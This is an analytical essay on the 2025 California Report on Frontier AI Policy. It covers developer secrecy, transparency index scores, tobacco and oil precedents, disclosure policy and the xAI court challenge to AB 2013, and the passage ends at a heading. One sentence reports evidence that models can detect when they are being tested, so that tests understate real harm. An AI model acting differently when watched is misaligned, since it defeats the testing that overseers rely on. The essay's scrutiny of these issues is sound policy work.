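# Information asymmetry and industry opacity in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy

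## What does the report say developers know that others do not?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, sets out policy principles for governing the most capable artificial intelligence models. A working group of scholars wrote it for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and published the final version on 17 June 2025. Much of their case rests on the claim that the companies that build these models know things about them that the government and the public do not, and that policy should begin by closing that gap.

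The models in question are foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that take a great deal of data and computing power to build. They can support many different applications, from chatbots to coding assistants. The company that builds a foundation model is its developer. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. The working group's examples, from March 2025, included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which newer models have since overtaken.

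Economists use the term "information asymmetry" when one side of a transaction knows more than the other. The usual example is a used car sale, where the seller knows the car's faults and the buyer has to guess. In AI policy, the developer knows more about a model than outsiders who have to make decisions about it, such as a state agency that wants to buy it or a legislator deciding whether to regulate it.

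### From a veto to a report

The report exists because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But the bill covered models based on their cost and scale, and Newsom thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He wanted someone to study where the technology was heading before the state regulated it, and said he would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

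He had people in mind. The same day, the California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), named the three who would lead the work:

- Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads UC Berkeley's college of computing and data science as its dean
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and a former justice of the California Supreme Court
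- Li Fei-Fei, co-director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI)

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie became the lead writers.

In December 2024, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes (2024), in *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, promised a draft in the first quarter of 2025 and a final version by the summer. They added that the work was their own scholarship and did not represent their institutions' positions. Both versions came out on schedule. The draft was published on 18 March 2025, when the California Governor's Office, in *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), invited comments from academics, experts and other interested parties. CalMatters reported that the deadline was 8 April. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the more than 60 submissions.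 The final report also lists 24 expert reviewers of the draft, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. The final report appeared while President Trump was pressing for a spending bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the California Governor's Office mentioned in its headline, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025).

The working group took no position on any particular bill. It offered principles for officials to consider when writing their own laws. Some readers of the draft thought this was too timid. Jonathan Mehta Stein, of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told CalMatters that the draft mostly urged the state to wait and see, and gave lawmakers little direction. Senator Scott Wiener, however, was already considering which recommendations could go into his next bill, SB 53. His office later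 promoted the bill as putting the group's recommendations into law, but noted in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the report endorsed no specific legislation.

Newsom's veto message asked for analysis that nobody had done, and did not complain that companies were hiding anything. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), later read the veto as a response to the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report that Bengio led. The dilemma is that regulators may choose useless measures if they act early on thin evidence, but may be too late if they wait. The working group relied on the same report for the state of the science, and found the evidence on the gravest risks, such as AI-assisted biological attacks, growing but inconclusive. So the group asked where better evidence could come from, and much of its answer was that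 the companies already had some.

### The argument, step by step

Bommasani and colleagues make this argument in parts, across their chapters on history (section 2), transparency (section 3) and the reporting of harmful incidents (section 4). The points below are drawn from all three.

1. Developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and what harm they might cause. Section 2.3 credits the frontier labs with "the most holistic information" on both. Section 3.4 adds that companies already produce, for their own internal use, much of what a disclosure law would ask for.
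2. Developers publish too little on the matters that count. In section 3 the authors call the most influential of them "extremely opaque on critical topics", a judgement they base on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard of what developers disclose.
3. Commercial incentives can keep it so. Companies need a return on their investment, and the authors recall in sections 2.3 and 2.4 how tobacco and oil companies played down risks that their own research had confirmed. Competitive pressure may also discourage openness without anyone intending it.
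4. Government therefore does three jobs with poor information: it buys AI systems, it designs policy for them and it enforces the law against their makers (section 3).
5. So policy should bring the information out. Developers should disclose more to the public, and a government-run system should collect reports of harm, which section 4 presents as a way to reduce "information asymmetries between government and industry".

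The report's argument about information asymmetry depends on the claim that developers know the most about their models, but the report cites no source for it. Most readers will accept the claim anyway, because a developer has the training records, the internal test results and the unreleased versions of its models.

The best support in the report comes earlier, in section 1.4, which reviews what companies had published about their own models in the first half of 2025. OpenAI rated its risk level "Medium" for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model might need the stricter safeguards it reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for assistance with cyberattacks. In each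 case, the company ran the tests and outsiders learned the result from the company.

These examples also show that the information asymmetry is partial, because some developers published alarming findings about their own products. Outsiders still can't learn from these disclosures what else the tests found or how long the companies had known, so only the developers know how large the asymmetry is.

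The report's argument about incentives requires only that AI companies have an incentive to stay silent. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy explicitly does not equate their motives with those of tobacco or oil companies, and it notes that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, which are documents that set out what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous. But if the incentive exists, an outsider can't tell a developer with nothing to report from one that is withholding information, so a duty to disclose makes sense even if most developers are honest.

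Section 3 lists ways in which government officials would benefit from more transparency, which implies that they now lack information they need. An agency that wants to buy an AI service has trouble doing due diligence on the underlying model. Legislators can't tell whether developers' existing safety practices already reduce risk to an acceptable level, and therefore whether a new rule is needed. Enforcement offices have limited staff and little information to help them decide which companies to examine more closely.

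### Three gaps under one name

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy refers in its executive summary to "current information deficits" in four areas: how developers acquire data, what they do about safety and security, how they test models before release, and what effects the models have once people use them. The phrase covers three separate problems, and more openness would solve only one of them.

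Developers know some things that they do not disclose, which is information asymmetry in the strict sense. Security is one example. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy observes that outsiders can't tell whether leading developers use several protective measures, such as access controls and systems for detecting staff who try to steal. The developers can tell, because if OpenAI or Google has a programme against insider threats, somebody there runs it. A developer could disclose in a short statement which measures it uses, though it might reasonably want to give the details to a government agency and keep them from the public. Developers also know, but do not disclose, whether they got their training data by crawling the web, buying a licence or paying people to write.

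Developers do disclose other things, but nobody outside can check them. Suppose a company announces that an outside group tested its new model before release. The reader doesn't know how many days the testers had, how much access they had, whether the company paid them, or whether they were free to publish a bad result. Bommasani and colleagues want answers to these questions. They cite the research organisation Epoch AI's testing of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, as a sign that the field needs firmer norms. Section 5.1 gives a starker case, in which outsiders may have no way to observe how much data a developer trained on. If a law applied only above a certain amount of data, the state would have to take the company's word on whether the law covered it. The report warns that an earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide this for themselves and met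 "widespread null compliance". More disclosure would not help much here, because the developer has already made its statement and someone independent has to test it.

Evidence gaps are things that nobody knows, including developers. According to Section 1.3, experts with the same partial evidence on AI-enabled attacks and loss of human control make very different forecasts, with some putting such dangers decades away and others within months. The report describes the methods for measuring what a model can do as "nascent and ad hoc". By 2025 there was also evidence that models could often detect when someone was testing them, so a test might understate the harm a model would do in real use. A developer could publish all its results in full and in good faith and still mislead readers, because it had misjudged the model itself.

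The California Report on Frontier AI Policy says in section 3.2 that "developers alone are simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology", above all its risks and harms, and that the value of a developer's transparency is limited by what the developer knows. This is consistent with its earlier statement that the labs hold the most complete information, since the best-informed party can still be badly informed. If the worst dangers are mostly ones nobody has discovered yet, a disclosure law will reveal less than the tobacco comparison suggests, because the tobacco companies already had evidence of the harm in their files.

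The California Report on Frontier AI Policy sometimes blurs the difference between what developers don't disclose and what they don't know. It finds that disclosure is worst for the effects of models after release, and it treats this as opacity, which is accurate in the sense that the public isn't told. But it concedes in section 3.1 that developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, may be poorly placed to track what people do with them, and in section 5.2 that developers "may not have this information" at all. Some of the missing disclosure is therefore due to developers not knowing. Section 4.3 proposes incident reporting as a remedy for "the information asymmetry between government and developers" over where risks are occurring, and recommends that users as well as developers submit reports. Including users is sensible because developers don't see all of the harm.

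These problems do not defeat the argument. The working group's motto, "trust but verify", already treats hearing from developers and checking what they say as separate steps, and section 1.3 cites the gaps in evidence as a reason to give outside researchers access. The group drew the necessary distinctions but did not always label them consistently. Some people who commented on the draft were confused about a similar point, and section 6.1 records questions about how policy can be based on evidence when incentives leave developers, governments and the public so unequally informed.

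### In the co-leads' own words

The three co-leads have said little in public about what AI companies know but don't disclose. When Newsom appointed them, Li told the California Governor's Office that governing AI well would "depend upon scientific evidence", and Cuéllar spoke of real risks that called for careful judgement. Chayes talked about a strong innovation economy, academic research and protection from "bad actors and grave harms". None of them mentioned undisclosed knowledge, which suggests, though it hardly proves, that the report's argument about it took shape during the writing.

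Their clearest later statement is a joint comment from all three on SB 53, which Newsom signed a year to the day after the veto. The California Governor's Office published it in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). They described the law, which was built on their own recommendations, in modest terms, saying it "moves us towards the transparency and 'trust but verify' policy principles" of their report.

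In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), about later work with the co-leads and others, Bommasani, the lead writer, said that frontier companies could be more open about how they mitigate risks. Policymakers could also give them reasons to let outsiders test models before release and to publish the results, along with how much time and access the testers had. Bommasani also warned that people have in the past used the demand for evidence to delay regulation, and have used partial evidence to make the science look less certain than it was.

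## What evidence does the report give, and how strong is it?

The working group offers two kinds of evidence that companies withhold important information. The first is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they publish and is the source of every percentage in the transparency chapter. The second is the history of the tobacco and oil industries.

### How the 2024 index worked

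Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched the index in October 2023 with researchers from Princeton and MIT. The working group relied on the second edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), which scored 14 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of public disclosure. Of these, 32 cover what goes into a model, such as data, human labour and computing power; 33 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards; and 35 cover its release and use. One indicator, for example, is whether the developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour.

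For the first edition, the researchers searched the web for information that companies had already published. For the second, they asked 19 companies to report on each indicator for one flagship model, and 14 agreed. Two researchers then independently scored every developer one or zero on each indicator. They disagreed on 206 of the 1,400 scores and settled those by discussion. The companies spent several weeks contesting their scores by email and video call, and they could gain a point by publishing new information.

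The researchers scored generously, usually rounding half-points up and giving a point to a developer that openly said it would not share the information in question. Even so, the totals ranged from 33 for the start-up Adept to 85 for StarCoder, a coding model from BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow.

### Checking the five percentages

The working group cites average scores on five topics. Three match the text of the index paper.

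| Topic | Figure cited | What the index paper gives |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 34% | 34% |
| Data sourcing | 32% | No subdomain has this name |
| Risks | 47% | Not in the text, but compatible with it |
| Mitigations | 31% | 31%, for safeguards applied to the model |
| Downstream impact | 15% | 15% |

The index divides its indicators into 23 subdomains and scores each subdomain by the share of available points that all the developers together earned. The downstream impact subdomain has seven indicators, so the 14 developers could earn 98 points between them. They earned 15, or 15%. No developer scored on four of the indicators, which cover the market sectors the model affects, the individuals it affects, where in the world people use it, and whether the developer publishes usage reports. On the other three, developers earned about a third of the available points.

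The same arithmetic can partly check the 47% for risks. That subdomain also has seven indicators, so 47% is 46 of 98 points. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues report that 12 developers described their model's risks, 8 demonstrated them, 5 evaluated unintentional harm and 4 evaluated intentional harm. Those add up to 29 points, so the other three indicators would have to add 17 of a possible 42, which is plausible. The 32% for data sourcing is harder to trace, because the working group doesn't explain which indicators it covers. The report's argument would change little without it, since it is so close to the figure for training data.

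The California Report on Frontier AI Policy incorrectly calls downstream impact the area of "systemically worst transparency." Downstream impact scored lowest of the 13 larger subdomains, but data access, which concerns whether outsiders can examine the training data, scored even lower, at 7%.

### From low scores to hidden knowledge

The working group cites the low subdomain scores but omits the overall average, which had risen from 37 to 58 in about six months. This makes developers look less transparent than they do in the index paper. But the rise was partly due to how the index was compiled. Information that companies published during the process added 14.2 points to the average, and the five companies that refused to take part were not scored, so they could not lower it. The average is also a poor test of the working group's claim that developers are opaque "on critical topics", because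 it includes a score of 93% for the user interface.

The report also leaves out a more awkward figure, the 89% that developers scored on capabilities. Capabilities are one of the two things the working group believes developers know best, and here developers seemed to be disclosing nearly everything. However, the scoring standard was very low. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) concede in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that earlier editions gave points for useless disclosures, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". In the 2025 edition, they asked which capabilities the developer had specifically trained for and how it had tested them, and the average score fell to 40%.

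The averages also overstate the best-known companies' transparency in some areas. On training data, StarCoder's developers were the only ones to score on who created the data, its copyright status, its licences and the personal information in it. The other 13, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, scored zero on all four. If the claim is about "the most influential" developers, 34% is probably too high.

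The bigger difficulty is that the index measures what developers publish, while the working group's argument is about what they know. A score of zero can mean that a company is withholding the answer or that it doesn't have one. Withholding is much more likely for mitigations, because a developer knows what safeguards it has built. The same is true of most questions about training data, where Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues point out that a company that lists its sources risks a copyright suit.

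The figure for downstream impact is the lowest and most striking of the five, but it is the weakest evidence of information asymmetry because developers often lack this information themselves. The same researchers write that developers "generally do not know how their foundation model is being used" unless the businesses that deploy it monitor use and report back, and some companies told them this. The figure is still some evidence, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can study the traffic, and Anthropic has published research on which economic tasks people use Claude for. However, outsiders can't tell from a zero how much a developer could have found out by looking.

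The index also excludes anything a company tells a customer or a government in confidence. Some developers said they shared much more with customers than with the public. This makes the index weaker evidence for one of the working group's own examples, the state agency that lacks the information to buy AI responsibly, because the agency may be able to get answers in a contract negotiation that the public could not.

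### The same people on both sides

Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, is the first author of the 2024 index. Percy Liang, a senior adviser to the working group, is also an author of that index. Alexander Wan, a member of the working group's writing and editing team, later became first author of the 2025 edition. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists an advisory board that includes Daniel Ho, a senior adviser to the working group, and Arvind Narayanan, who reviewed the group's draft.

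In a footnote to the chapter on incident reporting, Bommasani and colleagues disclose that some of them also wrote a federal advisory committee's recommendation that the chapter builds on. They did not add a similar note to the index figures, although a reader could find the shared names in the reference list.

This does not make the scores wrong. The researchers published each company's report and its score on every indicator, and the companies had weeks to object. But the people who chose what counts as transparency overlap with those who judged the results. The abstract of the 2024 index calls foundation models "extremely opaque", and the California report uses the same two words for their developers. The two documents are better treated as one judgement than as two independent ones.

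### The 2025 edition

The figures in the California report were a year old when it came out, and they covered models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. In December 2025, Wan and colleagues published new scores for 13 companies. The average was 40.69, down from 58. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last at 14. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

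It would be easy to conclude that AI companies became much more secretive in 18 months. Some did, but the two averages are not comparable, for three reasons:

- The questions changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 from scratch and adapted the other 36 from old ones, and they made several stricter on purpose.
- The companies changed. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22. Without them, the average is about 49.
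- Fewer companies cooperated. Only 7 of the 23 that the researchers approached submitted a report, or 30%, against 74% the year before. For the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral, the researchers compiled the information themselves with help from an AI agent.

Mistral's sharp drop therefore reflects both harder questions and its refusal to answer them. Meta's drop is stronger evidence, because Meta submitted its own report in both years. Some companies also clearly stopped disclosing information. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

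*MÖVE* (June 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, suggests that companies may be releasing models faster than they can document them. That may well be happening, but the change of indicators alone is enough to explain some of the drop.

The new edition does separate secrecy from ignorance better than the old one. A developer now earns the point if it states that it lacks the information and names the party that holds it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, both disclosed that they lack usage information from the companies that deploy their models. They scored 80% and 100% on usage data, against an average of 25%. A high score can now mean that a developer disclosed that it lacks the data, which is useful to know but doesn't provide the missing data.

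IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can answer nearly all of these questions and stay in business. It is less clear that OpenAI or Google could do so without more harm to their business. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, a small sum in this industry, and its customers are businesses that want assurances about what they are buying. Wan and colleagues found that the developers whose models are thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it. The California report is mainly about those developers, and they have more to lose than IBM from telling competitors how they work.

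### What tobacco and oil companies knew

The index can show that companies don't disclose information, but not that they are hiding anything bad. The working group turns to history for evidence of that.

Outside researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s. The British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published one of the first large studies in 1950, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. In 1954 manufacturers were paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty while privately funding research that reinforced the link. "Doubt is our product", one executive said. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later, after the companies had lobbied against a stronger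 warning, cigarette packs began to carry a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Lawsuits eventually made the companies' internal evidence public. In a 1998 settlement, the four largest companies agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

The oil companies' story starts in 1968, when the Stanford Research Institute told their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. The association's own task force later heard the Stanford engineer John Laurmann warn that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". In a booklet published six months later, in 1980, the association looked forward to more fossil fuel use and played down the climate risk. ExxonMobil's researchers projected future warming accurately, while the company told the public that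 such projections were speculative.

The working group writes that ExxonMobil's models had "63%-83% accuracy", a figure from a 2023 study by Geoffrey Supran and colleagues. It is unclear what it means for a forecast of rising temperatures to be 63% accurate. The range appears to be the share of the company's projections that were consistent with later warming. If so, most of the forecasts were good, which is enough for the California report's argument, but the report misdescribes the result. The report is also inconsistent about how much the companies knew. Section 2.4 calls their internal evidence "conclusive", while section 2.1 describes the consequences they documented as "speculative yet potentially irreversible".

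Neither case is a clean example of information asymmetry. By the mid-1950s anyone could read that smoking was linked to lung cancer, and the working group notes that ExxonMobil's findings agreed with independent academic projections. The public didn't know, however, that the companies' own scientists accepted the evidence their spokesmen were disputing. Publishing those internal findings would have made the companies' public campaigns very hard to sustain, so the cases support a duty to disclose internal risk research. They support independent checking even more, because the tobacco companies confused people about evidence that was already in print. Bommasani and colleagues also draw the lesson about independent checking.

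AI may be the hardest of the three cases for outsiders to study. Doctors could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, but people who want to test a closed AI model for dangers need access from its developer. The working group notes that companies' terms of service often prohibit such research. If a developer found something alarming, there might be no independent study to compare with its public statements.

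Another weakness is that the working group picked two industries already notorious for deceiving the public. Their histories show that companies with private evidence of harm sometimes hide it, but not how often. The California report also includes positive examples (pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts), but these concern successful regulation rather than companies that voluntarily disclosed evidence of harm.

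### Are AI companies different?

Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison was unfair because tobacco and oil companies did nothing comparable to what AI companies do. They pointed out that AI companies publish safety reports and "system cards" describing their models, release model weights, issue frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities, and invite outsiders to attack their systems in search of flaws.

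Bommasani and colleagues accept much of this, though they add that only time will tell whether AI companies live up to their public declarations. Their disclaimer about motives also covers "the same trajectory or incentives", which concedes more than it needs to, because the two histories would teach us little about AI if the incentives really were different. The argument rests on the weaker claim that AI companies can also lose money by publishing evidence of harm, and nothing in the comments contradicts that.

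The index partly supports the commenters. Every developer in the 2024 edition disclosed something new when the researchers asked. In the 2025 edition, 8 of 13 companies described how they protect their model weights from theft, some for the first time. But participation fell from 74% to 30% within about a year, which shows how quickly voluntary openness can lapse when companies aren't required to continue it.

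What companies publish also follows their commercial interests fairly closely. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies released results on what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

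## Why did the report favour disclosure over prescriptive rules?

The working group thought that government knew too little about frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues mostly recommended policies that would produce information and left specific precautions to later laws, although they could still have urged California to order them.

### The evidence dilemma

The report's reasoning starts from the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The working group's answer is "evidence-generating policy", whose first purpose is to produce the information that later policy will need. For example, a state could make developers publish the results of their tests for bioweapons risk. Officials would then learn about a real risk sooner. If there were no risk, developers would lose some staff time, and officials would have a reason to leave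 them alone. A ban on releasing certain models would do much more harm in that case.

SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, went further. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut a covered model down completely, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

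But SB 1047 also contained much of what the working group later recommended. It would have required developers to publish a redacted safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the attorney general, and it would have barred them from punishing whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the bill aimed in part at transparency about safety practices. They kept that part of its approach and made no recommendation about holding back dangerous models.

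Bommasani and colleagues don't reject prescriptive rules, though, and they praise some very detailed ones. California's building code limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, yet "homes get built every day". The federal government required seat belts in new cars in 1968, over the industry's opposition, and the government's safety agency estimates that belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year. They conclude that an industry can thrive under prescriptive rules if each rule has a particular reason and doesn't stop people using the technology for its purpose.

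These examples fit the working group's preference for gathering evidence before setting rules. The building code developed through "significant trial and error", and nobody yet knows what AI rule would be equivalent to its 7.5-inch stair. However, trial and error is a poor method if an error could be catastrophic, and the group admits that society has far less time to settle AI rules than it had for seat belts.

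The group uses the history of the internet to argue for acting quickly. In 1988 a Cornell student released a program, the Morris worm, that compromised 5–10% of all internet-connected machines within a day. Researchers had known about the underlying weaknesses for years, but policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time until the flaws were too deeply built in to remove. This history is a good reason to start collecting evidence now, but also to avoid spending too long collecting it.

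### What each instrument is for

The working group recommends four main instruments, and each deals with a different part of the information problem.

| Instrument | Problem it addresses | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Developers don't publish what they know | Everyone, with exceptions for sensitive details |
| Third-party evaluation | Outsiders can't check developers' claims, and developers miss risks | Whoever can fix the flaw, then the public |
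| Whistleblower protection | A company may conceal what its staff know | The company's board or a government body |
| Adverse event reporting | Nobody can foresee all the harm a model will do in use | Government agencies, which may share anonymised findings |

Bommasani and colleagues want more public disclosure in five areas:

- Data acquisition, meaning how the developer got its training data. This matters for copyright, but also for safety, because the data may contain images of child sexual abuse.
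- Safety practices, including the developer's reasons for judging a model safe enough.
- Security practices, especially how the developer protects model weights from theft.
- Pre-deployment testing, including how rigorous and independent the tests were, since people may mistake a test for an assurance of safety.
- Downstream impact, meaning who uses the model and for what. Here the group would look to the companies that host models, because they can count downloads and queries even when the developer can't.

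The California Report on Frontier AI Policy favours public disclosure because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm, and government has few people looking for it.

The working group defines third-party evaluators as those with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer. Thousands of potential evaluators exist, with more varied backgrounds than any company's staff, but many risk losing their accounts or being sued if their testing violates a model's terms of service. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor" that would legally protect good-faith safety research. The working group supports this idea and also wants a system for sharing researchers' findings, because a technique that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

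Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report violations of the law. A company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might not have broken any law, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider wider protection. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, wanted to go further and protect employees who disclose a risk to public safety even if the company has broken neither the law nor its own policy. That seems right for frontier AI, because the most worrying risk may be one that no policy covers.

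Adverse event reporting is the only one of the four measures designed to catch harms that nobody predicted. Developers would have to report certain incidents, and users could report them voluntarily. The California Report recommends defining incidents narrowly at first, so that serious ones aren't overlooked among trivial ones. It also warns that companies in other fields often fail to report incidents even when the law requires it.

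The report suggests that a developer could be exempt from mandatory incident reporting if it tested a model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This would weaken the system, because the point of collecting incident reports is to find out what the tests missed.

### Can companies disclose more at little cost?

Critics of mandatory disclosure worry that it could harm security, privacy, trade secrets and innovation. Bommasani and colleagues believe the AI industry could publish much more at "minimal, if any, cost" to its other priorities, because it is young and has no settled norms of disclosure. In their view, AI companies are not yet at the "Pareto frontier", the point where more of one good thing means less of another.

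The California Report on Frontier AI Policy claims that disclosure would take companies little extra work. Its best argument is that they already produce much of the information for internal use, but it offers no measurements to support the claim.

The Pareto claim is also hard to reconcile with the history of tobacco and oil. If disclosure costs so little, it is unclear why companies don't already do it. Sometimes they may lack a standard to follow. But the working group's own histories suggest that evidence of harm is bad for business, so disclosure may cost society very little and still cost a particular company a great deal. Bommasani and colleagues expect companies to benefit, because a developer with good, independently verified practices would face less risk in court. But a developer with alarming test results, whose disclosure the state needs most, would probably be worse off.

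Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that lawyers advise companies to be careful about writing down dangers, because a plaintiff can later use the document against them. A law that only made developers publish what they already had would give them another reason not to look for dangers. Casper and colleagues would therefore require developers to assess risks and document the results, which costs more than sharing existing files but is much harder to avoid by staying ignorant.

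### Security and trade secrets

On security, the working group would let developers publish general facts about a model's risks but disclose specific vulnerabilities first to the people who can fix them. Computer security researchers already work this way. The approach is less reassuring for open models, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

On trade secrets, the group holds that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. It can give more sensitive information to the government in confidence, provided the government can keep it safe. But an outsider will often struggle to tell what competitors already know, so companies could dispute much of what they are asked to publish.

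Elon Musk's company xAI has already taken that argument to court. On 29 December 2025, it sued over California's AB 2013, three days before the law took effect. The law, which Newsom signed in 2024, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering 12 topics, including the data's sources and whether it contains copyrighted material. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The judge declined to block it and found that xAI had not shown that the law would affect trade secrets, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026).

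### Compelled speech

xAI also argued that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. CDT, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, had warned the working group about this problem in its comments on the draft. The final report includes a short reply, that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the rule is not "unduly burdensome".

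The outcome of a case depends heavily on which test the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it rarely wins.
- Intermediate scrutiny, or the *Central Hudson* test, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
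- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient and covers factual, uncontroversial disclosures by businesses. The working group's reply borrows its language.

Judge Jesus Bernal ruled on AB 2013 on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the decision. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. But he applied *Central Hudson*, a tougher test than *Zauderer*, which the working group had in mind. The Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. Bernal found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning but had not shown that it was likely to, so California prevailed at this stage.

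xAI appealed, and on 18 November 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, to reverse the decision. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

The Ninth Circuit's other recent decisions are a worse sign for the working group's proposals than Bernal's ruling. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a case in which the court blocked a California law that made online services report on their products' risks to children, partly because the law forced businesses to "opine on" harm. On 9 November 2026 the court ruled on two California climate laws. Large companies must still report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). But the court held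 that California probably can't make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish reports on their climate-related financial risks.

These cases aren't about AI, but they suggest that it is safer for a state to demand facts than judgements. The working group wanted developers to disclose both their data sources, which are mostly a matter of fact, and their views on whether their models could help someone build a weapon, which involve much more judgement. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by asking which tests a developer ran and what the results were, without asking it to adopt the state's opinion of the danger.

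A broad ruling for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, could also endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief against the company, told Transformer that he expected the courts to lean towards California. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also filed a brief, arguing that transparency laws can disrupt technology companies' "information monopolies". The working group made a similar argument, which the institute used as a reason for courts to be lenient towards such laws.

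### Disclosure that changes nothing

Other critics think disclosure demands too little. They warn of "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents that make them look accountable and carry on as before. Bommasani and colleagues accept that disclosure alone does not prevent harm or compensate anyone for it. They propose making the information public, so that journalists, researchers and campaigners can put pressure on companies, and planning how officials will use it.

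This reason for favouring disclosure conflicts with the report's position on trade secrets. The more information a company gives the government in confidence, the less others can use. The conflict is manageable if officials have enough staff to read what companies submit, but some commenters on the draft doubted that California did.

CDT supported the draft's emphasis on transparency but thought that vague requirements would lead to token disclosures. It gave the example of a developer rating its model's overall risk as "low" or "medium", from which an independent researcher can learn almost nothing. CDT wanted developers to publish enough detail for experts to criticise and repeat their tests, and to explain how they decide that a risk is low enough for release. It also suggested reports at regular intervals, because a series of small updates can change a model considerably without a major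 release to prompt a new report.

CDT's most important criticism was that the draft left out independent testing before release. A safe harbor protects researchers who study a model the public can already use, when harm may already have started. The final report proposes that developers disclose how much access outside testers had before release, but not that they must provide any. The group's strict definition of a third party makes this harder to fix, because a company will rarely share an unreleased model without a contract. A law could require access and set its terms, so that testers didn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

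### Evidence as a reason to wait

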